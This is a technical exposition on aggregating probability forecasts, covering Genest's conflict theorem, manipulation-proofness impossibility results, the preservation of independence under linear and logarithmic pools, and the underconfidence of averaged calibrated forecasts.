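For example, forecaster 1's odds on b against c are 4 and forecaster 2's are 1/4, a ratio of 16. Shared evidence multiplies both odds by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 16. A group could adopt forecaster 1's forecast whenever their odds on some pair of worlds differ by a factor of more than ten, and use equal weights otherwise. This rule is arbitrary, but it preserves unanimity and is externally Bayesian as long as every likelihood is positive. Dietrich and List don't find the technical conditions that exclude such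 rules compelling in themselves, and conclude that the logarithmic pool still lacks a fully convincing axiomatic justification.

Dietrich later excluded these rules more naturally, by considering evidence that rules out worlds. Under the rule just described, the group starts with forecaster 1's forecast, so learning that c is false should raise its probability for a from 0.5 to 0.556. But a and b are then the only remaining pair, and the forecasters' odds on them differ by a factor of four, so the group switches to equal weights and gets 0.714. Dietrich proved that, with more than two worlds, only logarithmic pools with weights that sum to 1 pass this stricter test, provided that small changes in the forecasts never make the pool jump and that the group considers all worlds equally likely whenever every member does.

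### The conflict theorem

By the theorem in the previous section, a rule that has the marginalization property and preserves unanimity must be a linear pool. The only remaining question is which linear pools are externally Bayesian.

Suppose forecaster 1 has weight w, and all the others submit the same forecast, so that together they act as one forecaster with weight 1 − w. Let p be the probability that forecaster 1 gave the evidence before it arrived, and q the probability that the others gave it. Updating the pool produces an average of the new forecasts in which forecaster 1 has weight

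wp / (wp + (1 − w)q).

Pooling the new forecasts directly gives her weight w. When p and q differ and the new forecasts also differ, the two results agree only if w is 0 or 1. The same argument applies to each forecaster, so the only externally Bayesian linear pools are dictatorships, in which one forecaster has all the weight.

Genest published the conflict in a second 1984 paper, *A conflict between two axioms for combining subjective distributions*, whose summary says the resulting consensus "ignores all but one of the opinions expressed". The theorem is often stated with more premises than it needs. Pennock and Wellman, for example, state that no rule can combine marginalization, external Bayesianity, unanimity and the absence of a dictator, but according to Koliander and colleagues, Genest derived dictatorship from marginalization and external Bayesianity alone.

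Unanimity is unnecessary because external Bayesianity can replace it. If every member gives an event probability 0, learning that the event is false changes nobody's forecast, so the pooled forecast can't change either. But external Bayesianity requires the pooled forecast to be updated by Bayes' rule, which gives the event probability 0 afterward. The pool must therefore have given it probability 0 from the start. This excludes the only alternative to the linear pool that marginalization allowed, a fixed distribution with a fixed weight. Koliander and colleagues consider only forecasts that are positive everywhere, where this argument doesn't apply, and they prove the result for that case differently.

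The theorem applies only when there are at least three worlds. On a single yes-or-no question, marginalization imposes no constraint, and averaging log-odds is externally Bayesian. A forecasting site that asks unrelated yes-or-no questions can therefore avoid the conflict as long as nobody combines the answers.

Koliander and colleagues show that a weaker requirement, which they call generalized Bayesianity, doesn't help. It lets the group update by Bayes' rule with its own likelihood function, chosen in advance and possibly different from the members'. In their proof, one forecaster gives an event probability 2/3 and the others give it 1/2, and then evidence arrives that is twice as likely if the event is true. The forecasts rise to 4/5 and 2/3. If all the members had said 1/2, they would all have moved to 2/3, and so would the group, so the group's likelihood function must also double the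 odds. But with a weight of one half on the first forecaster, the linear pool's odds are 1.4 before the evidence and 2.75 after it, not 2.8. The pool's odds double exactly only when the first forecaster's weight w satisfies w² = w, which again means 0 or 1.

### Letting the weights move

A repair follows from the formula in the proof. When evidence arrives, the aggregator can multiply each forecaster's weight by the probability she had given that evidence, then rescale the weights to sum to 1. In the three-world example, the forecasters had given "c is false" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. Equal weights become 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.6 × 0.556 + 0.4 × 0.833 = 0.667, the same figure as pooling first gives. In the radio example, both forecasters had given the broadcast a probability of 0.6, so their weights stay equal, and the ordinary linear pool therefore gives a dry day a probability of one third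 in either order.

This is Bayes' rule applied to the question of which forecaster is right. As Koliander and colleagues describe, engineers use the idea to track moving objects. They run several Kalman filters, algorithms that estimate an object's position from noisy measurements, and give each filter a different model of the object's motion. They then average the estimates, weighting each by the current probability of its model. The accuracy guarantee for mixtures in a later section relies on the same weights.

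With moving weights, the group updates as a Bayesian would and keeps the marginalization property at every moment, because it uses the same weights for all events. Genest's theorem doesn't apply because the procedure doesn't depend on the current forecasts alone, as a pooling rule does. Two panels with identical forecasts today can announce different probabilities if their members made different predictions in the past, so an aggregator who receives only today's forecasts can't use the method.

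The repair also assumes that one forecaster is right. If forecaster 1 gives each of ten successive observations a probability 1.5 times as high as forecaster 2 does, her weight rises from one half to about 98%. Over time, the group therefore comes to rely almost entirely on one forecaster, even when each knows something the other doesn't, which is close to the dictatorship it was trying to avoid.

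The weights can also depend on the current forecasts alone. For example, each forecaster's weight can be inversely proportional to her current probability for world a. The weights are equal at first, since both forecasters assign 0.5 to a. After c drops out, the weights become 0.6 and 0.4, and the pooled probability of a is again 0.667. The rule is externally Bayesian because it averages the forecasters' odds on every world against a, and shared evidence multiplies those odds by the same factor for everyone. But the choice of a is arbitrary. With b as the reference world, the weights start at 0.2 and 0.8, and the pool assigns 0.16 to b and 0.34 to c, although the two forecasters' opinions about b and c are mirror images. The rule also lacks the marginalization property, as the theorem requires, since the pooled probability of b depends on the forecasters' probabilities for a.

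### Whether a group has to be Bayesian

According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, the objection that a pooled distribution is nobody's belief applies to both external Bayesianity and marginalization. The objection is convincing when a panel publishes the pool once as a summary. It is less convincing when a group keeps acting on its pooled probabilities, because the bettor in the example above takes the group's money whether or not anyone believes those probabilities.

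A related reply is that a good Bayesian aggregator may violate external Bayesianity too. A supra-Bayesian treats the members' forecasts as evidence and updates her own prior on them. Dietrich notes that the resulting beliefs need not satisfy any of the group requirements he studies. She may violate external Bayesianity because the updated forecasts alone carry less information than the original forecasts together with the evidence. Someone who sees only 0.556 and 0.833 can't tell which forecaster had expected c to be false. Dietrich answers that the supra-Bayesian's beliefs belong to an outside planner, not to the group.

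Dietrich also mentions a defense of averaging that replaces Bayes' rule with another way of revising beliefs, called imaging. Imaging moves the probability of each excluded world to the worlds most similar to it, whereas Bayes' rule rescales the probabilities of the remaining worlds. If c is snow and the most similar world is b, rain, both forecasters move all of c's probability to b and end up with 0.5 each for a and b. The linear pool then also gives 0.5 to each, whether they update before or after pooling. Dietrich accepts the Bayesian framework, in which he calls the failure to update by Bayes' rule a "death penalty" for averaging.

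### Dietrich's six kinds of Bayesian group

Dietrich separates two questions that the usual definition combines. The first is who learns the evidence, which could be everybody, a single member, or any subgroup. The second is whether the group assigns a probability to the evidence. A group that forecasts the weather usually assigns one to "it will not snow", but may not assign one to "the radio forecast rain". Groups tend to assign probabilities to far fewer events than their members do, so much of what they learn has no group probability and has to enter through a likelihood function.

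For each combination, he asks which rules make the group's beliefs change by Bayes' rule. The linear pool fails in all six cases unless one forecaster has all the weight, and sometimes even then. Every rule that succeeds is a rescaled product of powers, like the logarithmic pool, but the weights need not sum to 1:

| Who learns the evidence | The group has a probability for it | It may lie outside the group's events |
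|---|---|---|
| All members | At least one weight positive | Weights sum to 1 |
| One member | All weights positive | Every weight is 1 |
| Any number of members | All weights positive | No rule works |

The first column is permissive because the evidence only sets some probabilities to 0, and any positive power of 0 is 0. The pool therefore reflects public news as long as at least one member has positive weight. News that only one member learns affects the pool only if she has positive weight.

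In the second column, the weights determine how many times the group counts the evidence. Evidence that everyone has seen counts once if the weights sum to 1, while evidence that only one member has seen counts once if that member's weight is 1. Giving every member a weight of 1 leads to the multiplicative pool with a uniform reference distribution. A later section discusses using that pool for private information. A group of two or more can't meet both conditions, so no rule counts both kinds of evidence exactly once.

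Dietrich doesn't conclude from this that groups can't be rational. A group with a probability for everything it might learn would stay in the first column, where suitable rules exist. The impossibility affects groups that lack such probabilities and still want to respond correctly to everything they learn. That describes nearly every real panel, so the exception he allows rarely applies.

The positive results also assume that at least one world gets a positive probability from every member. Without that assumption, four of the six requirements exclude every rule, and the other two allow only rules that depend on a single member.

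### A case for geometric pooling from private evidence

External Bayesianity concerns evidence that everyone shares. Baccelli and Stewart (2020), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, reach the same pool from private evidence. In their model, all members begin with the same prior. Each then learns a different true event, updates, and announces her new probabilities. Everyone knows in advance which events each member might learn. The right answer is the common prior updated on everything the members have learned.

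Suppose the common prior over four worlds is (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). One member learns that the first world is false and announces (0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.167). Another learns that the second is false and announces (0.571, 0, 0.286, 0.143). Together they know that only the last two worlds are possible, so the correct probabilities are 0.667 and 0.333. The logarithmic pool gives these figures. It assigns zero to any world that either member has ruled out, and on the remaining worlds both forecasts are proportional to the prior. Because the weights sum to 1, the prior counts once. A plain product of the two forecasts would count it twice and give 0.8 and 0.2. The linear pool with equal weights gives the two excluded worlds a combined probability of 0.536.

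Baccelli and Stewart prove that, in this setting, geometric pooling is the only method that always gives the right answer. They attribute its success to the veto, which critics usually consider a serious defect of the logarithmic pool. They describe their requirement as a low bar, but it is also narrow, because a zero gives the group everything a member has discovered only if the discovery rules worlds out with certainty. In the earlier monster example, neither expert's search was conclusive, and the logarithmic pool gives the third bed 94.6%. Multiplying the two forecasts, which is correct if the beds started out equally likely and the experts' errors are independent, gives it 99.8%. The result is a good argument against averaging when members may have excluded different possibilities, but a weak one for the logarithmic pool when evidence is uncertain.

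### Honest reporting

So far we have assumed that members report what they believe. Dietrich and List (2023), in *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation*, ask whether a pooling rule can remove every opportunity for manipulation. A member can manipulate the pool on an event if the pooled probability differs from her own and she can move it toward her own by submitting a false forecast. Because this definition concerns only opportunities, it requires no assumptions about what members want.

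Linear pools are easy to manipulate. In the three-world example, forecaster 1 believes (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and the linear pool is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). If she reports (0.5, 0.5, 0), the pool becomes (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which is closer to her opinion on both b and c.

Dietrich and List prove that, with more than two worlds, every rule that accepts all possible forecasts and preserves unanimity can be manipulated unless it is a dictatorship. Their proof shows that a rule that can't be manipulated must have the marginalization property, which means it pools each event on its own. Suppose a member could raise the pooled probability of an event from x to y by changing only her answers about other events. If her own probability for the event is above x, she can profit by making the change. If it is x or lower, she can profit by making the opposite change when the pooled probability is y. Together with unanimity,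 the marginalization property makes the rule a linear pool.

The second half of the proof uses another consequence of non-manipulability. If a member adopts the pooled probability, the pool must not change. Linear pools fail this test unless they are dictatorships, in which one member has all the weight. With equal weights, reports of 0.7 and 0.5 give 0.6, but if the first forecaster then moves to 0.6, the pool drops to 0.55.

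This theorem doesn't cover the logarithmic pool, because that pool doesn't accept every forecast, but it is no safer from manipulation. If forecaster 1 knows that forecaster 2 will report (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), she can submit roughly (0.235, 0.753, 0.012) to make the pool equal her true forecast, (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). She couldn't do this with the linear pool, because she would have to give c a probability of −0.2.

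Feys (2026), in *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers*, proves that with three or more outcomes, no externally Bayesian pooling rule can be continuous and nondegenerate, treat all forecasters alike, and prevent them from moving the pooled forecast closer to their true opinion by misreporting it. Feys asks whether the people who fund an automated trading pool on a blockchain could choose its pricing formula by vote. Under an existing equivalence between these markets and prediction markets, combining the funders' preferred formulas is the same problem as combining probability forecasts.

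"Closer" here refers to the Aitchison distance, which compares the logarithms of the ratios between probabilities. On that scale the logarithmic pool is an ordinary average, and a member can always pull an average toward her own view by exaggerating. A rule that resists exaggeration has to be something like a median, which depends on the order of the reports but not on how extreme they are. Feys shows that in this setting a rule can be both an average of this kind and resistant to exaggeration only if it follows a single member. The theorem doesn't cover members who judge closeness in some other way.

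Neither impossibility result applies to a single yes-or-no question. For such a question, the median of an odd number of forecasts resists manipulation and is also externally Bayesian. Shared evidence adds the same amount to every forecaster's log-odds, so the same forecaster stays in the middle and the pooled forecast changes exactly as hers does.

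## Shared judgments that two events are independent

Forecasters who disagree about how likely two events are may still agree that neither event tells us anything about the other. Events A and B are independent under a probability function P if

P(A and B) = P(A) · P(B).

If B has positive probability, A and B are independent when learning B leaves the probability of A unchanged. A pooling rule preserves independence if A and B are independent under the pooled forecast whenever they are independent under every forecaster's. Pennock and Wellman report that the usual argument for requiring this is that knowing which events are independent is central to understanding a subject, so the pool should keep any judgment of independence that all the forecasters share.

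### Why averaging creates correlations

Suppose one forecaster gives A and B a probability of 0.9 each, another gives them 0.1 each, and both consider the events independent. Their probabilities for "A and B" are then 0.81 and 0.01. With equal weights, the linear pool gives each event 0.5 but gives "A and B" 0.41 instead of the 0.25 that independence requires. Someone who adopts the pool and then learns B must raise her probability for A from 0.5 to 0.82.

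This happens because B is evidence about which forecaster is right. As the previous section showed, updating a linear pool multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability she gave the evidence. Learning B changes the weights from one half each to 0.9 and 0.1, so the pooled probability of the other event becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Flips of a coin with an unknown bias behave the same way. No flip affects another, but each head makes it more likely that the coin favors heads.

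For two forecasters with weights w and 1 − w, who give A probabilities a₁ and a₂ and give B probabilities b₁ and b₂, the pooled probability of "A and B" differs from the product of the pooled probabilities by

w(1 − w)(a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂).

The pool therefore preserves independence only if one forecaster has all the weight or the two forecasters agree on the probability of A or of B. Elkin and Pettigrew trace this result to work by Laddaga in 1977 and by Lehrer and Wagner in 1983. If the forecasters disagree only mildly, the pool stays close to independence. In an example from Pennock and Wellman, one forecaster gives both events 0.5 and the other gives them 0.8 and 0.6. The pool gives "A and B" 0.365, while the product of its probabilities for A and B is 0.3575. With more forecasters, the disagreements can also cancel. Suppose one forecaster gives both events 0.9, a second gives both 0.1,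 a third gives A 0.9 and B 0.1, and a fourth gives the reverse. Their forecasts average to 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.25 for "A and B", so the pool treats the events as independent.

Elkin and Pettigrew cite a 1996 argument by Kyburg and Pittarelli that a group whose pool loses a shared judgment of independence will accept bets that lose money whatever happens. The linear pool's prices are coherent, however, so they can't produce a certain loss by themselves. The group loses only if it also treats the events as independent, as its members do, and prices "A and B" at the product of its prices for A and B. In the first example, it would buy a ticket on "A and B" for 0.41 and sell it for 0.25. The argument therefore doesn't work against a group that accepts the correlation in its pooled forecast.

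Pooling can also erase a shared judgment that two events are dependent. Jehle and Fitelson (2009) require that two people who revise their opinions after a disagreement keep any judgments of independence or dependence they shared. Suppose one person gives 0.4 each to "both" and "neither", and 0.1 each to "only A" and "only B", while another gives 0.1 each to the first two and 0.4 each to the last two. Both think the events are dependent, but the first sees a positive relation and the second a negative one. With equal weights, the linear and logarithmic pools both give every combination 0.25, which makes the events independent.

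### When the logarithmic pool keeps independence

If the only worlds are "both", "only A", "only B" and "neither", and all have positive probability, then A and B are independent exactly when

P(both) · P(neither) = P(only A) · P(only B).

In the logarithmic pool, the ratio of the left side to the right side is the weighted geometric average of the members' ratios, because the rescaling constants cancel. If every member's ratio is 1, the pool's ratio is also 1. For the forecasters at 0.9 and 0.1, the pool gives each event a probability of 0.5 and "A and B" a probability of 0.25.

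This can fail when the worlds contain more detail. Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, describe an aid agency that consults two experts who both think drought combined with political instability causes famine. Suppose both experts give drought and instability a probability of 0.5 each, consider them independent, and believe famine requires both. If drought and instability both occur, expert 1 gives famine a probability of 0.8 and expert 2 gives it 0.2.

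| | Both, famine | Both, no famine | Only drought | Only instability | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expert 2 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.263 | 0.263 | 0.263 |

The pool gives drought and instability a probability of 0.474 each and gives both together 0.211. If the events were independent, the probability of both would be the product, 0.224, so they are no longer independent under the pool. The linear pool averages the experts' probabilities, which keeps the events independent here because the experts agree on the probability of drought.

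The logarithmic pool loses independence in this example because the experts disagree about famine in only one of the four combinations. If they also disagreed in the other three, with one expert splitting 0.8 to 0.2 and the other 0.2 to 0.8, the probabilities of all four would shrink in the same proportion, and rescaling would restore them.

### The impossibility theorems

Carl Wagner proved in 1984 that pooling rules do not preserve probabilistic independence if they have eventwise independence, meaning that the pooled probability of each event depends only on the forecasters' probabilities for that event. Dietrich and List note that the exceptions are degenerate rules such as dictatorships. If a rule with eventwise independence also preserves unanimity and there are at least three worlds, it must be a linear pool, and the formula above shows how it fails to preserve probabilistic independence.

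Genest and Wagner extended the result in 1987 to rules that satisfy the likelihood principle from the previous section. These rules pool each world separately before rescaling. If there are at least five worlds, the only such rules that preserve every shared judgment of independence are dictatorships. According to Dietrich and List, this excludes all non-dictatorial linear, logarithmic and multiplicative pools.

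The number five matters because two events divide the worlds into four combinations. With fewer than four worlds, at least one combination is empty, so the events can be independent only if one of them has probability 0 or 1. With four worlds, the logarithmic pool preserves independence. With five, one combination contains two worlds, as in the famine example.

That example also shows how the proof works. If the experts change only how they divide the probability of "drought and instability" between famine and no famine, the likelihood principle requires the other three worlds to keep the same values before rescaling. Drought and instability can then remain independent only if the values of the two worlds with both drought and instability always have the same total. The logarithmic pool does not keep that total fixed, since it gives 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 when the experts divide the probability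 in opposite ways and 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25 when both divide it evenly. To keep the total fixed for every division, the function that sets these values must be a weighted sum of the experts' probabilities, possibly plus a constant. Genest and Wagner then show that the only such rules that preserve independence are dictatorships.

They concluded that preserving independence is not a reasonable requirement. The requirement is strong because some events are independent only by numerical coincidence. On a fair die, "even" and "1 or 2" are independent because their joint probability is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, even though the same roll determines both. A group has little reason to preserve that independence if its members start to doubt that the die is fair.

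Pennock and Wellman therefore consider a weaker requirement that covers only the events a modeler names, such as drought, instability and famine, and not every combination of them. But they prove that no rule can satisfy even this requirement while also satisfying the likelihood principle, preserving unanimity and avoiding dictatorship. If unanimity weren't required, a rule could ignore the forecasters and make all worlds equally likely, which would make all the named events independent.

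### Pooling networks of events

A forecast on 30 yes-or-no events must cover more than a billion possible combinations of outcomes. Networks make such forecasts manageable by recording which events bear directly on which others. In a Bayesian network, arrows point to each event from its "parents", and the forecaster supplies only the event's probability for each combination of its parents' outcomes. A Markov network connects events with lines instead of arrows. Once we know the outcomes of an event's neighbors, the events it is directly connected to, learning the outcomes of other events in the network doesn't change its probability.

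Pennock and Wellman ask whether a pool keeps a network on which all forecasters agree. In general:

| Shared structure | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| A and B are independent, and there are no other events | Lost | Kept |
| A bears on B and C, which are independent given A | Lost | Kept |
| A and B are independent, and both bear on C | Lost | Lost |

The logarithmic pool preserves the structure in the second row because it is externally Bayesian. If we update the forecasts on whether A happened and then pool them, only B and C remain uncertain, so the argument for four worlds applies. In the third row, C is still uncertain when we ask whether A and B are independent, and disagreement about C can affect the answer, as it did with famine.

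More generally, Pennock and Wellman prove that the logarithmic pool preserves any shared judgment that an event is independent of some events given the outcomes of all the rest. It therefore preserves every shared Markov network. If the forecasters' Markov networks differ, the pool fits a network that contains every line found in at least one of theirs. To use this result with Bayesian networks, we first connect any two parents of the same event and drop the arrows. This adds a line between drought and instability, because both are parents of famine.

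A network for the linear pool would generally have to connect every event to every other. An aggregator can instead keep the forecasters' networks separate and average their answers to each question. But Pennock and Wellman prove that computing the linear pool's probability for an event given its parents is NP-hard, even when all the forecasters use the same network, so no known method does this efficiently in every case.

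Pooling each conditional probability separately preserves a shared Bayesian network, but the result depends on the direction of the arrows. In an example from Pennock and Wellman, two forecasters give A probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. They give B probabilities of 0.4 and 0.8 if A happens, and 0.6 and 0.3 if it doesn't. With an arrow from A to B, averaging gives "A and B" a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If both forecasters reverse the arrow without changing their opinions, averaging gives 0.333.

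Pennock and Wellman prove that no rule can pool each conditional probability separately, preserve unanimity, avoid dictatorship, and give the same result for every ordering of the events. The theorem follows from the conflict in the previous section. Separate pooling amounts to the marginalization property for an event that comes first in the network, and to external Bayesianity for an event that comes last, since all other events may then be its parents.

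### Agreeing on causes first

Bradley and colleagues accept that no reasonable rule preserves all independence, but they reject Genest and Wagner's conclusion. They argue that a group should keep a shared judgment of independence if it rests on a shared judgment about causes. Probabilities alone can't show whether it does, because experts can agree that X and Y are independent given Z but disagree about the causes. One may think X causes Y through Z, another that Y causes X through Z, and a third that the three are unrelated. Wagner (2009), in *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation*, also tries to preserve only "epistemically significant" independence, and looks for methods suited to a particular set of forecasts instead of a rule for all possible sets.

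Bradley and colleagues propose that the group first agree on a causal network and then pool each variable's probabilities given its direct causes. In the famine example, this keeps the probabilities of drought and instability at 0.5 each and the probability of both at 0.25. The experts' probabilities of famine given both average 0.5, so the pooled probability of famine is 0.125. The method avoids Pennock and Wellman's theorem because its result depends on the causal network as well as the probabilities. Reversing an arrow changes the causal claim, so it may change the result.

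The method also lets the group give a climatologist more weight on rainfall and a political scientist more weight on conflict, which a linear pool can't do. It can require fewer probabilities from each expert, such as 9 instead of 15 for one network of four yes-or-no variables.

Taking a majority vote on each arrow of a causal network can produce an invalid network. Suppose one expert thinks that crop yields affect famine, which affects conflict. A second thinks that famine affects conflict, which affects yields, and a third thinks that conflict affects yields, which affect famine. Each arrow has a two-to-one majority, but together the arrows form a circle, which a causal network can't contain. Bradley and colleagues prove that with three or more variables, a rule that accepts all possible networks, never produces a circle, and decides each arrow separately and without a bias toward yes or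 no must always adopt the same expert's network.

The problem disappears if the experts agree on the order in which things happen and draw arrows only from earlier to later events. Otherwise, the group can require a large majority for each arrow. With four variables, ruling out circles requires more than three quarters of the experts to support each arrow. But a high threshold can leave the network with almost no arrows. If everyone thinks that one variable affects another, but they disagree about the intermediate steps, every arrow may fall short of the threshold. The pooled network would then show the two variables as independent, even though every expert considers them related. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off but don't resolve it.

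They also don't specify what an expert should report if she rejects the agreed network. If asked for the probability of conflict given poor crop yields, she could give her ordinary conditional probability, her probability if someone deliberately reduced the yields, or the probability she would hold if the group's network were correct. These three probabilities can differ when she thinks that yields and conflict are correlated but that yields don't cause conflict.

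The causal argument is weaker when the aggregator thinks one forecaster is right but doesn't know which. Successive coin flips don't cause one another, but someone who doesn't know the coin's bias should still treat them as correlated. Likewise, even if the experts are right that a drought can't cause instability, a drought can still support the expert who expected both.

Preserving independence can also mean changing a probability that everyone agrees on. Suppose one expert gives drought 0.9 and instability 0.1, the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9, and both consider the two independent. Each expert then gives a 0.09 probability that both events happen. The causal method with equal-weight averaging gives 0.25, and so does the logarithmic pool when drought and instability are the only questions. The linear pool keeps 0.09 but makes the events negatively correlated. If exactly one expert is right,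 0.09 is correct whichever one it is. Using 0.25 makes sense only if the aggregator thinks both experts are overconfident and the truth about each event lies somewhere between their forecasts.

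## Why averaging calibrated forecasters gives an underconfident forecast

Averaging calibrated forecasts can produce an underconfident one. *Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions* (Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera, 1995) describes an insurance broker who must estimate the chance that a 42-year-old travelling salesman will crash his car in the coming year. The broker's tables show that 11% of 42-year-olds and 18% of travelling salesmen have an accident each year, but they have no entry for people who are both. Each table is calibrated by construction, since 11% of the people given an 11% risk by the age table do have accidents. Averaging the two figures gives 14.5%. If the broker did this for every customer, the estimates would tend to be too close to the accident rate of the whole population.

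### Calibration and sharpness

To state calibration in symbols, let Y be 1 if an event happens and 0 if it does not, and let p be a forecaster's probability for it. Then, for every value that p can take,

P(Y = 1 given p) = p.

The probabilities on the left can be frequencies in a long record of forecasts or the beliefs of someone who is about to hear the forecast. In the second reading, a forecaster is calibrated if you would adopt their probability after hearing it and nothing else. Dawid and colleagues point out that the two readings have the same mathematical form, so a theorem about one also holds for the other.

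Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of the outcomes. For yes-or-no events, a forecaster is sharper the further her probabilities are from the base rate (the overall frequency of the event). We can measure this by the variance of her probabilities. With a base rate of 0.5, the variance is 0 for someone who always says 0.5 and 0.25 for someone who always correctly says 0 or 1, though both are calibrated. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, describe the goal of forecasting as maximizing sharpness while staying calibrated.

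Many forecasts concern quantities instead of events. Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025), in *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, forecast the date of the first hard freeze of the season in Norway and nearby regions, which matters to farmers. Such a forecast gives a probability for every possible date. To check it, we look up the probability that it gave to the freeze coming on or before the day when it actually came. If the forecast gave a 30% chance of a freeze by October 20 and the freeze came that day, the result is 0.3. This number is called the probability integral transform, and it is the outcome's percentile in the forecast. (When a forecast puts a lump of probability on a single value, a random draw decides where in the lump the percentile falls.)

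A forecaster of quantities is calibrated in this sense if the percentiles at which outcomes fall in her forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that a tenth of outcomes fall in the lowest tenth of her forecast distributions, for example. Evenly spread percentiles have a variance of 1/12. The variance is lower if her forecasts are too wide, because outcomes land near the middle too often, and higher if they are too narrow, because outcomes land in the tails too often. Statisticians call forecasts that are too wide overdispersed, and they are the counterpart of underconfident probabilities. Cunen and colleagues check whether the percentiles have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1/√12, or about 0.289.

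Gneiting and Ranjan prove that for yes-or-no events this test is equivalent to the definition of calibration above. With three or more outcomes it is weaker, and they construct a forecast that passes it even though its probabilities are wrong every day. We can read their three outcomes as no rain, light rain and heavy rain. On half of all days the forecast is (0.5, 0.5, 0), while the true frequencies are (0.75, 0.25, 0). On the other half it is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), while the true frequencies are (0.25, 0.375, 0.375). The errors on the two halves cancel, so the percentiles are evenly spread. This forecast fails a stricter requirement, auto-calibration, under which the outcomes must follow the forecast on each set of days with the same forecast.

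### Two forecasters with independent signals

Suppose an event has a prior probability of 0.5. Two forecasters each see a signal that is right 80% of the time, and the signals err independently. Each forecaster says 0.8 if their signal points to "yes" and 0.2 if it points to "no", so both are calibrated. The table shows how their equal-weight average performs.

| Forecasts | Share of cases | Average | How often the event happens |
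|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.8 | 34% | 0.8 | 94.1% |
| One 0.8, one 0.2 | 32% | 0.5 | 50% |
| Both 0.2 | 34% | 0.2 | 5.9% |

If the event happens, both signals point to "yes" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If it doesn't, both still point to "yes" with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. So when both forecasters say 0.8, the event happens 0.64/0.68, or 94.1%, of the time.

The average is underconfident only when the forecasters agree. A calibrated forecaster's 0.8 is correct over all the cases in which she says 0.8, including some in which her colleague says 0.2. In those cases the event happens half the time, as the average predicts. For the event to happen 80% of the time overall, it must happen more often than that when her colleague also says 0.8.

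The average is also less sharp than either forecaster. Its probabilities have a variance of 0.061, compared with 0.09 for each forecaster's. Someone who knew both forecasts could use the probabilities in the right-hand column of the table, which have a variance of 0.132. The logarithmic pool also gives 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, so it is no improvement here.

The same happens with forecasts that can take any value. In a simulation that Gneiting and Ranjan reuse from their earlier work, the chance of an event depends on the sum of two normally distributed signals, and each forecaster sees one of them. If each signal has a variance of 1 and both happen to equal 1, each forecaster says 0.76, which is correct given the signal they see. The average is therefore also 0.76, but the chance given both signals is 0.977.

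### A proof for yes-or-no events

Let p₁ and p₂ be calibrated forecasts, and let q = w·p₁ + (1 − w)·p₂ be their linear pool, with w strictly between 0 and 1. Let E denote the average over all cases. Any calibrated forecast p satisfies E[Yp] = E[p²], because the outcome Y averages p among the cases with any given value of p.

We can now compare the two sides of this equation for the pool. Since both members are calibrated,

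E[Yq] = w·E[p₁²] + (1 − w)·E[p₂²].

Expanding the square of q gives

E[q²] = w²·E[p₁²] + (1 − w)²·E[p₂²] + 2w(1 − w)·E[p₁p₂].

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

E[Yq] − E[q²] = w(1 − w)·E[(p₁ − p₂)²].

If the pool were calibrated, the left side would be 0. The right side is 0 only if the two forecasters always agree, so the pool is uncalibrated if they ever disagree.

The mean of the pooled forecast q equals the base rate, because each member's mean forecast does. A positive difference therefore means that events tend to happen more often than forecast when q is above the base rate and less often when q is below it. In the two-signal example, the difference is 0.25 × 0.32 × 0.36 = 0.0288. As q rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the event's frequency rises by 0.44 instead of 0.3.

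"Underconfident" here means too close to the base rate, which may be far from 0.5. If 2% of loans default, a pooled forecast of 10% from calibrated forecasters will usually be too low, because it is too close to 2%. The pool is underconfident over its record as a whole, but it can be exactly right at particular values, as it is at 0.5 in the example.

With more than two forecasters, the right side becomes a sum over all pairs, where forecasters i and j contribute wᵢwⱼ·E[(pᵢ − pⱼ)²]. The error therefore grows with disagreement. If two calibrated forecasters get equal weight, differ by 0.1 in 4% of cases and agree in the rest, the sum is only 0.0001.

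### The same result for quantities

Hora proved in 2004 that a weighted average of two different calibrated forecasts of a continuous quantity is never calibrated. According to Gneiting and Ranjan, his proof used Fourier analysis. Their own proof is shorter, applies to more than two forecasters and to other kinds of quantities, and also shows the direction of the error.

The linear pool averages the forecasters' probabilities for every range of values, so the outcome's percentile in the pool is the weighted average of its percentiles in the members' forecasts. Suppose one forecaster gives a 30% chance of a freeze by October 20 and another gives 50%. If the first freeze comes that day, it is at percentile 0.3 for one, 0.5 for the other and 0.4 for their equal-weight average. Each calibrated forecaster's percentiles have a variance of 1/12. The variance of an average can't exceed the largest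 variance among the things averaged, so the variance of the pool's percentiles is at most 1/12. It equals 1/12 only if every outcome falls at the same percentile for all the forecasters. Otherwise it is smaller, which means the pooled forecast is too wide.

Suppose a temperature's departure from its long-term average is the sum of three independent parts, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. One forecaster sees the first part and another sees the second. Each correctly forecasts a normal distribution centered on the part she sees, with a variance of 2 for the parts she doesn't. The linear pool, which averages the two distributions, has an average variance of 2.5, because the gap between their centers adds to the spread. But the pool's center is closer to the truth on average than either forecaster's, with a mean squared error of 1.5 rather than 2. The pool is underconfident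 because its variance is larger than its actual mean squared error.

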